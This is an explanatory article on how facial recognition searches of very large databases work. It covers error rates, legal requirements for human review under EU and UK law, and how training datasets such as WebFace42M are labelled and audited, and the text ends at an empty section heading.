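# Human oversight of facial recognition on very large databases

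## How facial recognition searches work and where people check them

Facial recognition is a biometric technology that estimates how alike two faces are. Police forces, border agencies and companies use it mostly to identify people in photographs. The software compares an image of an unknown person (the probe) with a stored set of images of known people (the gallery) and returns the faces most like it. Takeo Kanade built the first fully automatic system in 1973, and for decades afterwards engineers chose which features of a face the software should measure. In the 2010s, neural networks began to learn those features from large collections of photographs, as Kim, Jain and Liu describe in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025). Accuracy rose so much that police now routinely search millions of faces. The software still makes mistakes, and the usual safeguard is to have a person check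 its results. The UK Home Office assures the public in its guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) that "a trained police officer will always check what the system has found".

### From a face to a template

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Training on examples, rather than a programmer, sets its adjustable values, which often number many millions. When an agency enrols someone in a gallery, the system finds the face in the image, checks that the picture is good enough to use and feeds it through the network. The network produces a fixed-length list of numbers, commonly a few hundred, which engineers call a template or an embedding. The system stores this template for later comparison. Some systems also keep the photograph so that a person can settle doubtful cases by eye.

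The numbers are useful because of how developers train the network. They start with photographs that carry labels telling which ones show the same person. One influential method, which came with a system named FaceNet, takes three photographs at a time: an "anchor", another picture of the same person, and a picture of someone else. The aim is that

distance(anchor, same person) + margin ≤ distance(anchor, other person),

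where each distance is measured between templates and the margin is a small fixed number. Whenever a trio breaks this rule, the training procedure nudges the network's values so that the two pictures of one person move closer together and the stranger's moves away. After a very large number of such corrections the network also handles faces that were not in the training set, so an agency can enrol a new person without training it again. All of this leans on the labels. If two strangers carry the same name in the training set, the procedure pulls their templates together.

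A template combines everything visible in the face, including scars, expression and signs of age, and nobody can tell from it which feature produced a match. Kim and colleagues list this opacity among the field's open problems. Anyone who checks the software's work therefore sees only a score and two photographs, with no explanation of the match.

### Similarity scores and thresholds

The software compares two faces by computing a similarity score from their templates. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the templates, treated as arrows in a space with one dimension for each number in a template. If the arrows have length 1, the cosine is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. For example, with templates of only two numbers, faces at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while faces at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.96, −0.28) score about 0.35.

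The threshold is the score above which the software reports a possible match. Some British police forces set it at 0.6 for live cameras, according to the UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST). At 0.6, the software would report the first of these toy pairs and ignore the second. Vendors scale their scores differently, so 0.6 in one product may not mean the same as 0.6 in another. Nor does a score of 0.6 mean there is a 60% chance that the faces belong to the same person.

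No threshold separates all true matches from all false ones. Lighting, pose, ageing, glasses and blur lower the score of two pictures of the same person, while twins, relatives and unrelated lookalikes can score high. *A Tale of Two Errors*, by Greg Fiumara of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains how testers measure the overlap. They run millions of comparisons and separate the scores for pairs of the same person from those for pairs of different people, so they can count both kinds of error at any threshold. Raising the threshold cuts false matches but loses true ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Whoever runs the system chooses the balance, and the Home Office guide assigns that choice to the police.

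### Verification and identification

Unlocking a phone is verification, a one-to-one comparison. The phone checks a new face against its owner's stored template. A passport gate does the same with the picture in the passport. Identification is a one-to-many search. The software compares the probe with every person in the gallery because nobody has claimed an identity for it to test. National identity schemes may do both. They verify holders one at a time, and at enrolment they may search a new person's data against everyone already enrolled to find people who have enrolled twice, a process known as deduplication.

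An operator can run a search with or without a threshold. With a threshold, the software may return nothing, which suggests that the person is not in the gallery. Without one, it returns a candidate list of fixed length, ranked by score, whether or not the right person is there. NIST (2019) calls a search without a threshold "investigation" and reserves "identification" for searches with one. When an investigative search is for someone who was never in the gallery, every face on the list is wrong, and only the reviewer, who compares the probe with those faces, can prevent a false lead. Review is necessary even with good software, because in NIST's tests, for at least 5% of images, the correct person often came top of the list with a score too weak to tell a true match from a false one.

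### Three error rates and a gallery of 1,000

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold. It describes single comparisons, so it suits verification. A search makes many comparisons at once, so it needs two other measures. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return at least one possible match. The miss rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the right person.

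Suppose a gallery holds 1,000 people and the threshold gives a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, which Fiumara offers as a reasonable setting for a phone. An operator submits a probe of someone who is not in the gallery. Each of the 1,000 comparisons has a 0.9999 chance of staying below the threshold, and the chance that all of them do is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 0.905. The false positive identification rate is what remains:

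1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 0.095, or 9.5%.

In 200 such searches, about 19 would return at least one innocent person. If the operator then runs 200 searches for people who are in the gallery, and the software fails to return the right person in six of them, the miss rate is 3%.

A setting that works well on a phone therefore produces a false lead in nearly one in ten searches of a gallery the size of a large school, and with this kind of software the share rises as the gallery grows. The formula, from NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, applies to software that treats a search as a series of separate one-to-one comparisons, as most products do. A significant minority work differently, and some of those adjust their scores so that gallery size doesn't affect the false positive identification rate. The rate for products in this minority can be found only by testing them with real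 searches.

Measured error rates vary widely with the images. Kim and colleagues report that the best software misses 0.13% of people when NIST compares visa photographs with border photographs in a gallery of 12.4 million. Faces from street cameras are harder to match. In 2023 the UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that two British forces use for live recognition and found that it missed 11% of people on the watchlist. With 10,000 images on the watchlist, the false positive identification rate was at worst 1 in 6,000.

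A false positive rate depends on whether the errors are counted against all the faces scanned or only against the alerts. In 2024–25 the Metropolitan Police's live cameras produced 2,077 alerts, of which 2,067 were true. POST gives the false positive rate as 0.0003%, which is consistent with ten errors among about 3.3 million faces. The same ten errors make up about 0.5% of the alerts that officers had to judge. An officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the larger percentage, since the smaller one describes the risk to a passer-by.

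### Searches after the event and searches in the street

A retrospective search starts from a stored image, usually after a crime. In England and Wales, an investigator sends a still from a security camera, phone or doorbell to a trained operator, who uses software to compare it with the custody photographs police take of people they detain. The software lists the most similar images. The operator decides whether any of them shows the same person and passes a supposed match to an investigating officer, who reviews it again and looks for other evidence. Police forces treat the result as intelligence, not evidence, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software. These two human checks do not guarantee a correct result. POST links retrospective software to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. In the United States, the FBI's system also returns a ranked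 list of candidate photographs, and Biometric Update's *FBI's AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn't keeping up* points out that much then depends on whether investigators test the suggestions or simply accept them.

Live recognition compares every face that passes a running camera with a gallery called a watchlist, a small set of people the police are looking for. Most people match nobody, and the system deletes their data at once. When a score exceeds the threshold, nearby officers receive the camera still and the watchlist picture. They have little time to compare the two and decide whether to approach the person, who is walking away.

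Some British forces also use a phone app that has features of both methods. When an officer stops someone who is unable or unwilling to give a name, the officer takes a photograph and uses it to run a search. The search takes place during a live encounter, as with a street camera, but the officer chooses whom to search for.

### The size of the databases

Published database sizes are hard to compare because they count different things. India's national identity scheme, Aadhaar, records fingerprints and irises as well as faces. Its operator, UIDAI, counts identity numbers, and it estimated that about 90 million of these belonged to people who had died as of February 2026. UIDAI's *Enrolment Dashboard* (2026) has the latest total. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) gives a figure for face images at the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS),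 based on its reporters' review of federal records. Biometric Update's *DHS's biometric power shift raises oversight concerns* instead counts profiles in IDENT, the department's main biometric system. For the FBI's Next Generation Identification system, Biometric Update's *Biometric surveillance infrastructure grows as FBI, Leidos deepen partnership* gives the number of fingerprint records, which is a poor guide to how many faces the system holds.

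| Database | Size | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar, India | 1.447 billion | identity numbers ever issued | UIDAI, May 2026 |
| Aadhaar, India | 1.349 billion | estimated living holders | UIDAI, February 2026 |
| DHS databases, US | more than 1.2 billion | face images | Bloomberg News, February 2026 |
| IDENT, US | more than 300 million | biometric profiles | Biometric Update, August 2025 |
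| FBI Next Generation Identification, US | more than 160 million | fingerprint records, not faces | Biometric Update, July 2025 |
| Police National Database, UK | about 19 million | searchable custody images | *Summary*, December 2025 |

POST gives a lower figure for the British database, over 16.5 million facial records, possibly because it used a different date or way of counting. The European Union's shared biometric matching service, which serves the Union's border, visa and police databases, is also very large. So is the system run by Clearview AI, a US company that sells searches of photographs it has copied from the web. Kim and colleagues cite a report that the largest known database holds 50 billion faces. That is about six times the number of people alive, so the figure must count images, not individuals.

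Reviewers' workload depends on the number of searches as well as the size of the gallery. British forces run about 25,000 searches of the Police National Database a month. The FBI, which covers a far larger population, told prospective suppliers to plan for an average of 4,800 face searches a month, FedScoop reported. An agency can also quickly enlarge its gallery by using another organisation's database. It emerged in 2024 that British police had searched the passport database, which holds images of more than 45 million people.

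Face data is sensitive because anyone with a camera can collect it from a distance without the subject's knowledge. A leak does lasting harm because people cannot change their faces as they can a stolen password.

### Where people check the software

Someone first has to define what the human check should achieve, and the law settles part of that. People then have work to do at each of these points:

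1. They label the photographs that train and test the software, and correct wrong names.
2. They choose the threshold, weighing false matches against misses for the gallery they actually have.
3. They keep the stored records correct, so that each face carries the right name and the organisation still has a lawful reason to hold it.
4. After a retrospective search, a reviewer compares the probe with the faces on the candidate list and may reject all of them.
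5. When a live camera or phone app signals a match, an officer compares the images and decides whether to act while the person is still there.
6. Before an arrest or any other serious step, an investigator looks for evidence that does not depend on the face.
7. Auditors go back over a sample of past searches, including some that returned nothing, and measure how often the software and its reviewers were wrong.

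## Deciding what the human check must achieve

A rule that a person must check each match does not specify what the check must achieve. A reviewer who glances at two photographs and clicks "confirm" complies with it, and so does one who spends half an hour comparing ears, scars and hairlines and rejects every candidate. An agency has to distinguish between these two checks before it can decide how many reviewers to employ, how to train them or whether to trust the matches they confirm. Philosophers have developed a standard for this, called meaningful human control. Legislators and courts have put parts of it into law, but gaps remain, and the European Union has postponed some of its most detailed rules.

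### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action after launch. Many governments agreed that people should keep such control over these weapons, but engineers and lawmakers had no detailed definition of it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) supplied one intended to cover civilian systems too.

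They argue that a person can be present without having control. Someone whose job is to press a button when a light comes on is "in the loop" but has neither the information nor the options to change much. Someone with real power over the outcome may still be unable to use it well, because they cannot respond properly under the circumstances or misjudge what the machine can do.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action when the process that produced it can respond to reasons and is their own. A man with a severe phobia of open spaces may see strong reasons to help someone in the street and still stay indoors, so his decision process does not respond to reasons in the required way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine and the people around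 it as a single decision process and set two conditions for it.

They call one condition tracking. The process must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. To make this precise they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what a person would have believed if the facts had been different. Applied to a face search, tracking requires that:

- if the candidate were not the person in the probe, the process would reject the candidate;
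- if the candidate were the person in the probe, the process would accept the candidate.

Both statements have to hold across a range of circumstances, so a lucky correct answer does not count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the software had learned to detect snow. A reviewer who accepts a match because both men have the same beard and head tilt makes a similar mistake.

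The other condition, tracing, requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person who helped design, deploy or operate the system, and who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. That person need not be present at the critical moment. For example, a drunk driver may be incapable of sound judgement at the time of a crash but is still responsible for it, because they chose to drink beforehand.

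### The two conditions in one search

Suppose a shop's camera photographs a burglar. A police operator uses the still to search a gallery of custody photographs, with no threshold, and gets a candidate list of 20 faces. The operator thinks the top face is the burglar's and sends it to an investigator.

The process should respond to the need to find the burglar and to leave everyone else alone. The software cannot do this by itself because, without a threshold, it always returns 20 faces. The process as a whole can do so only if the operator is ready to reject all 20 and the investigator is ready to reject the operator's choice. It must also respond to later facts, so the investigator should drop the lead on learning that the man at the top of the list was in hospital on the night of the burglary. If the force keeps pursuing him to meet a monthly target for identifications, the process is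 responding to the target instead.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not say how reliable the process must be, leaving that to a judgement about the purpose. This is a real gap for anyone who has to run a system, though probably an unavoidable one. A police force can tolerate many wrong leads in a search for a missing child if checking each one takes only a phone call, but not when it is about to arrest someone.

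Tracing can fail even when everyone involved is careful. In their military example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody both understands the weapon and feels answerable for its use, which creates a responsibility gap. The same could happen in the burglar case. The vendor's engineers know that scores from dim, angled stills are unreliable and expect the police to allow for it. The investigator knows that an arrest is a police decision but takes a high score to mean a near-certain match. Naming a responsible officer would close this gap only if the officer also learned what the scores mean.

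In their account, control can also come from decisions made well in advance. They suggest, for instance, that a driverless car unable to deal safely with cyclists might remain under control if it had its own lane. An agency can similarly refuse to search with images too poor for anyone to compare. They also note that control does not make a purpose good. A government that used skilled and attentive reviewers to identify peaceful protesters could satisfy both conditions for control, so an agency should decide separately whether a search should happen at all.

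### A five-part test

The two conditions are too abstract to inspect directly. In practice they come down to five things that an outsider can look for.

| Part | What to ask about a search | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Does the reviewer see both original images and know how often searches with such images go wrong? | The screen shows a score and no error rate |
| Time | Can the reviewer finish comparing the faces before anyone acts? | Reviewers confirm matches within a second or two |
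| Skill | Has the reviewer passed a test on pairs of faces with known answers? | The only proof of skill is a certificate of attendance |
| Authority to refuse | Can the reviewer reject every candidate without needing permission or risking a penalty? | Reviewers almost always pick someone from the list |
| Record | Can an outsider find out who decided, what they saw and why? | The file contains only the accepted match |

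Information, time, skill and authority let the process track the facts. A record makes it possible to trace a decision to a responsible person, provided the person it names had the other four. Having more of one does not make up for lacking another. A skilled reviewer who must judge 400 alerts in a shift still has too little time, and a detailed record of hurried decisions does not make them more accurate.

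The warning signs, especially a low rate of refusal, need some interpretation. Almost all of the Metropolitan Police's live alerts in 2024–25 were true, so officers would have been right to accept nearly every one. Some searches, however, always return a list of candidates, even when the person is not in the gallery, and this may be the case in many of them. Reviewers who nearly always find a match on such lists are probably accepting false matches.

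### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, classes remote biometric identification as high-risk. The European Commission's *Recital 17* page defines a remote biometric identification system as one that identifies people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. This definition covers live street cameras and searches that use a still image from a crime scene. It seems to exclude deduplication at an enrolment office, because a person who sits for an enrolment photograph is actively involved.

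The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the main provision on human oversight. The company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without weighing contrary evidence. The Commission's *Article 26* page adds that the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

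The two articles cover the information, skill, authority and record parts of the test in some form, but they cover time only if "support" includes it. Neither article specifies how many wrong matches a reviewer has to catch. The wording on automation bias is particularly weak, because a warning on the screen might satisfy it even if reviewers did not change their behaviour.

#### Two people for each identification

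For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also prohibits the deployer from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to recital 73 of the Act, the rule exists because an incorrect match has serious consequences. The two people may come from different organisations, and one may be the system's operator.

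The protection depends heavily on the word "separately". Take searches in which every returned face is wrong, and suppose, purely for illustration, that a reviewer mistakenly accepts a face in 20% of them. If a second reviewer is equally fallible and the two make their mistakes independently, both accept the wrong face in

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4%, of these searches.

But a close lookalike that fools one person is likely to fool another. If the second reviewer accepts half of the faces that fooled the first, the figure is 10%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees with it, the figure stays at 20%, no better than with one reviewer. Requiring both reviewers to accept a match also means missing more true matches. If each reviewer independently rejects 10% of true matches, together they miss 19%.

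This rule may not cover much of the use that worries people most. It does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force cannot exempt itself because it thinks a second reviewer is too expensive, but a national parliament can exempt it by law. The force would then need only the ordinary oversight required for every high-risk system.

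#### Decisions based solely on the software

Article 5 also prohibits police from using real-time remote identification in publicly accessible places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must authorise the use. In an urgent case the police may start first, but they must request authorisation within 24 hours, and if it is refused, they must stop at once and discard the data and results. Under Article 5(3), nobody may rely solely on the system's output to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person. Live use is especially risky, according to the Act's preamble, because its effects are immediate and there are limited opportunities for further checks or corrections.

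Article 26(10) has a similar rule for retrospective searches by police. It forbids adverse legal decisions based solely on the output and bans untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat or a missing person. Police need authorisation for a targeted search for a suspect, either beforehand or within 48 hours, unless they are making an initial identification from objective facts directly linked to the offence. That exemption matters because many retrospective searches are done to identify an unknown face in a crime-scene image. Police must also document each use in the case file.

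The weak point in both rules is the word "solely", because neither specifies how much a person must contribute before a decision no longer rests on the software alone. An officer who looks at the two faces, agrees with the match and makes an arrest has contributed an opinion, but one based on the same two photographs. The phrase "adverse legal effect" narrows the rules further, since an arrest has such an effect but a few questions in the street may not.

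### Which EU duties apply in December 2026

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Its stated reasons are that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

| Rule | Systems | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5, limits on live police use | all | in force since 2 February 2025 |
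| Articles 14 and 26 | new types of system, first marketed or used on or after 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26 | older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |
| Articles 14 and 26 | other older systems | only if the design changes significantly |

According to the preamble of the amending regulation, a system counts as old if at least one unit of the same type and model was lawfully on the EU market or in use before the cut-off. A police force could therefore buy a new copy of an existing product in 2028 and still have until August 2030 to comply. A private company could use such a product indefinitely without these duties, as long as the supplier left the design largely unchanged. The EU's own border, visa and police databases fall under a separate provision with a deadline at the end of 2030.

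As of December 2026, the AI Act does not yet require two-person confirmation of face matches, training for reviewers or search logs. Its ban on relying solely on the software covers live police cameras but not retrospective searches. The binding rules for retrospective searches come from data protection law and national law.

### Data protection law and "meaningful" involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, which are tighter for biometric data. The article would probably apply if a bank froze an account because of a face match that no human had reviewed. The GDPR does not cover police investigations, which fall under a separate directive on law enforcement. Article 11 of that directive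 prohibits solely automated decisions with adverse legal or significant effects unless the law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention.

To stop organisations evading Article 22 with a token reviewer, the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU data protection authorities, said in guidelines revised in 2018 that oversight must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A person who routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it does not count. The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on the score in deciding whether to grant a loan. The court was not considering facial recognition, but by the same reasoning a company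 that supplies face matches might itself be making decisions if its customers nearly always act on them.

In the United Kingdom, where the AI Act does not apply, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act contains parallel provisions for the police. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations that declare particular kinds of involvement meaningful or not.

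This is a better question than whether a person was present, and it leads to the five parts of the test. But the Act does not list those parts, and a minister could use the power to make regulations to strengthen or weaken the human check. The regulations could require evidence that reviewers sometimes overrule the software, or declare that one officer's confirmation is always enough.

### The Bridges judgment

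The leading British case on police facial recognition addressed reliance on a human check. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition in the city. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found the deployments unlawful because the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, and because the force's data protection assessment was deficient.

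The court also found a breach of the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect people of different races and sexes, among other groups. South Wales Police had never tried to establish whether its software was biased by race or sex. The lower court had been reassured that an officer reviewed each possible match before anyone intervened, but the Court of Appeal did not think this sufficient. The duty requires an authority to take steps to find out whether such bias exists, and an officer who looks at one match at a time will not discover that the software makes more errors with one group than another. The judges added that people also misidentify others, which is why criminal courts warn juries about eyewitnesses.

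The judgment established that a police force cannot use human review as a reason not to test its software. The court did not find that the software was biased, or hold that human review is worthless. The EU's Court of Justice used partly similar reasoning in 2022, in a case on the automated screening of air passengers' records. It accepted a system with a substantial number of false positives, but said that the system's suitability depended essentially on whether the human verification afterwards worked properly.

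### Can people do what the rules ask?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world and doubted that such rules can work. Some prohibited solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials remain free to overrule the software, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. All of them depended on people being able to spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but the experiments Green reviewed suggest that people mostly cannot. They judge the software's advice poorly, deferring to it when it is wrong and overriding it when it is right, and neither training nor explanations of its output reliably solve the problem.

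Green's more serious charge is that the rules do harm. An agency that could not defend a flawed system on its merits can make it acceptable to the public by promising that a person will review the results. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on an employee at the end of the process rather than on the officials who bought the software or the company that sold it. The Home Office is open to this criticism when it assures the public that a trained officer will always check what the system has found, without saying how often the check succeeds. Green wants agencies to show that a system is appropriate, and to produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned, before a democratic body decides whether they may use it.

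Face searches support part of this argument, because telling reviewers to be careful does not remove two difficulties. Reviewers have no explanation of the score to examine. The lookalikes at the top of the list are also there because they are hard to distinguish from the person in the probe image, and a larger gallery supplies closer ones.

The best reply to Green is that an imperfect check can still remove many errors, and that an agency can measure how many. Suppose that half of the roughly 25,000 monthly searches of the Police National Database were for people who are not in it, and that operators wrongly picked a face in 20% of those searches. The half and the 20% are invented, and reviewers' real accuracy varies a great deal from person to person. Investigators would then receive 2,500 false leads a month. Abolishing the check and sending them the software's top candidate every time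 would raise that to 12,500, five times as many.

This reply depends on measuring reviewers' performance well. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper on the AI Act, describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on how well oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a police force has a training course and a button marked "no match". Finding out whether reviewers catch errors requires giving them searches with known answers, including some where every face is wrong, under their usual time pressure and on their usual screens. The tester then counts the wrong faces they accept and the right ones they reject.

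Green and the defenders of human review both want evidence that oversight works, but they disagree about what is likely to happen in practice. Green fears that agencies will announce the check, skip the test and keep the system however it performs. An agency can answer that only by committing itself in advance. It must publish a limit on the share of wrong faces its reviewers may accept, have someone independent measure the actual share, and say what it will do if reviewers exceed the limit, such as raising the threshold, searching a smaller gallery or ending that type of search.

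## Labelling the images that train and test the software

Developers need one set of photographs labelled by identity to train a face recognition network and another to measure how often it errs. A reviewer who later compares a probe with a candidate cannot see labelling mistakes in either set. Training sets have become far too large for people to label, so developers use earlier face recognition software to do most of the labelling. People check a small sample of the labels, or none.

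### Why training needs so many labelled faces

FaceNet learned from photographs in groups of three, but many later systems are trained to sort photographs by name. The network keeps a reference arrow for each name in the training set, in the same space as the templates. For each photograph, training turns the template towards the arrow for the correct name and away from the others. ArcFace, a widely used version of this method, adds a fixed margin to the angle between a template and its own arrow, which makes the network group each person's pictures more tightly.

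The network needs images of many people to learn what distinguishes one person from another, and many images of each person to learn how age, light and pose change a face. Google trained FaceNet on 200 million images of 8 million people, as Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2022) note in *WebFace260M*. In *Efficient, Validation-Free Intrinsic Quality Estimation for Large-Scale Face Recognition Datasets*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 4, 12 and 42 million images from one source. Accuracy on a common benchmark rose with the number of images, from 90.36% to 94.37% and then 96.26%.

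Wrong labels, known as label noise, can pull strangers' templates together. They can also push one person's templates apart when that person's photographs carry two names. In *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024) found Arnold Schwarzenegger under three identities in one popular training set.

### How long people would take

Suppose a person needs five seconds to decide whether a photograph shows the person named. For the 260 million images in WebFace260M, the largest public collection, the work would take

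260,000,000 × 5 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 361,000 hours,

or about 180 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. That would settle only whether each photograph fits its name. Nobody would yet have checked whether two of the 4 million names are the same person. The names form about 8 trillion pairs, and at five seconds a pair they would take more than 5 million working years.

Five seconds is also optimistic if the labels are to be good. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *The Devil of Face Recognition is in the Noise*, asked volunteers to label pictures of 30 celebrities in three ways. Those who answered "yes" or "no" to one face at a time labelled more than 1,000 an hour, but they were the least accurate when the aim was to let few wrong faces through. Those who had to find the person in the full picture and draw a box round the face labelled only 180 to 300 an hour, but they found over 90% of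 the right faces and accepted under 10% of the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues suspected that the easy task made people careless, especially after a long session.

Wang and colleagues then used the slower method on 2 million raw images, which took 50 annotators a month. At that pace, 260 million images would take one person about 540 years. But they used the fast yes-or-no method when they had to clean samples of several million images from other collections.

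### From MS-Celeb-1M to WebFace260M

MS-Celeb-1M, released in 2016, contained about 10 million images of 100,000 celebrities. Its makers typed each name into a search engine and kept about 100 results. They didn't check the images because cleaning would have been expensive and because they wanted to encourage training methods that could cope with errors. Wang and colleagues cleaned a sample of 3.7 million of these images by hand, which left 1.76 million. Later researchers commonly put the share of wrong labels at about half.

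Other groups produced cleaner editions, partly by software and partly by hand. The best known are MS1MV2, with 5.8 million images, and MS1MV3, with 5.2 million. These editions still contain errors. In *Different Defects, Different Effects*, Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026) found 1,887 cases in MS1MV3 where one person seemed to have two or more labels. They also found about 51,000 images that their software classed as drawings, statues and other things that are not photographs of people.

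Zhu and colleagues built WebFace260M from a much larger list of 4 million names, 1 million from MS-Celeb-1M's list and 3 million from the film database IMDb. They downloaded 25 to 200 Google image results for each name. No team could clean that many images by hand, so they designed a procedure that needs no human intervention.

### How WebFace cleaned itself

The procedure starts with a "teacher", a network already trained on MS1MV2, and runs as follows:

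1. The teacher computes a template for every image filed under a name. A clustering program groups the similar ones, keeps the largest group and discards the rest, on the assumption that most search results for a name show the right person.
2. The program averages the templates left under each name and compares these averages between names. If two score above 0.7, it merges the names into one person. If they score between 0.5 and 0.7, it deletes the name with fewer images.
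3. Zhu and colleagues train a new network on the cleaned images. This "student" becomes the next teacher and cleans the original 260 million images again from the beginning.

After three rounds, they removed near-identical pictures, defined as those scoring above 0.95. They also removed people who seemed to appear in popular test sets.

| Stage | Identities | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Before cleaning | 4,008,130 | 260,890,076 |
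| After round 1 | 2,437,140 | 50,672,354 |
| After round 2 | 2,176,427 | 47,352,741 |
| After round 3 | 2,070,870 | 46,220,417 |
| Near-identical pictures removed | 2,070,870 | 43,977,802 |
| Test subjects removed | 2,059,906 | 42,474,558 |

The result, WebFace42M, keeps about one face in six. From a sample, Zhu and colleagues estimated that fewer than 10% of its labels are wrong, so up to 4 million images could be mislabelled. Even so, a network trained on WebFace42M did much better on their own test than one trained on MS1MV2. At a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, it failed to match 2.98% of same-person pairs, compared with 9.88% for the other network.

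### The software decides who is who

The procedure is circular, because the program uses the teacher's similarity scores to decide which pictures show the same person, and the next network learns from those labels. If the teacher scores two sisters at 0.72, the program merges them, and the student learns to treat them as one woman. If the program cannot connect a man's pictures at 25 with those at 70, it drops the smaller set, and the student gets no training on the hard case. Since error rates differ between demographic groups, the cleaning may also do more damage to some groups' data than to others'.

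Zhu and colleagues tested whether the choice of teacher matters. A weak teacher produced a much worse training set, while a stronger one trained on a collection called Glint360K made almost no difference. This is reassuring about random errors but less so about errors the teachers share, because Glint360K was built from MS1MV2, so both teachers learned from descendants of MS-Celeb-1M. Zhu and colleagues stopped after three rounds because benchmark scores had levelled off, and no person had to confirm that the labels were right.

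People also make mistakes when they label faces. When Zhu and colleagues built a test set by hand, they let annotators choose only celebrities they already knew. They reasoned that even experienced researchers struggle to recognise strangers who look alike. Wu and colleagues had people judge 24,000 pairs of images, then rechecked the pairs where the human answer conflicted with a high or low score from the software. The software had made some of the mistakes, because of lighting or covered faces, and the annotators had made others. Human checks of labels are most useful when the checker has information the software lacks, such as personal knowledge of the face or the web page the picture came from.

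### Test subjects in the training set

A test should use people who do not appear in the network's training data, just as an exam should use questions the students have not practised. Wu and colleagues found that 46.93% of the people in LFW, a long-established test set, also appeared in the training set MS1MV2. They measured a modest effect on ordinary accuracy scores. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (Dai, Taha and colleagues, November 2026) examined the effect at the very strict settings that large galleries require.

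#### The audit

Dai and colleagues checked WebFace42M for the subjects of IJB-C, a widely used test set of about 3,500 people. Zhu and colleagues had named IJB-C among the sets whose subjects they removed, using a cut-off of 0.7. The new audit avoided a cut-off chosen by hand. It used a network trained on Glint360K rather than on WebFace, and it worked in three steps:

1. For each test subject, the network compared up to eight images with one image of each of the 2,059,907 identities in WebFace42M and recorded the highest score.
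2. To learn how high a score can go by chance, Dai and colleagues took 4,000 identities from WebFace42M itself, hid each one's own entry and recorded the best match among the two million others.
3. They flagged a test subject only if the score exceeded 99.9% of those chance results, which put the cut-off at 0.5208.

The audit flagged 510 subjects, or 14.3%. Of these, 148 scored above 0.7, so the published procedure should have removed them.

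An annotator then examined a sample of 100 flagged subjects, comparing several images from each dataset without seeing the score. In 42 cases the training image was too poor to judge, often because it was blank or severely blurred. The annotator confirmed 40 of the other 58 as the same person. After weighting for how they drew the sample, Dai and colleagues put the confirmed share at 69.2%, which implies that about 9.9% of IJB-C's subjects are in the training set. The confirmed share would fall to 50.7% if every unjudgeable case were counted as a false alarm, and rise to 79.5% if all were counted as correct.

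This is a rough estimate, based on 58 judgements by one annotator, but the check showed that above a similarity of 0.55, higher-scoring flags were hardly more likely to be right than lower-scoring ones. It also showed that 184 of the 510 flags came from 30 training images, many of them corrupted, which a person could inspect in a few minutes.

#### The effect on the miss rate

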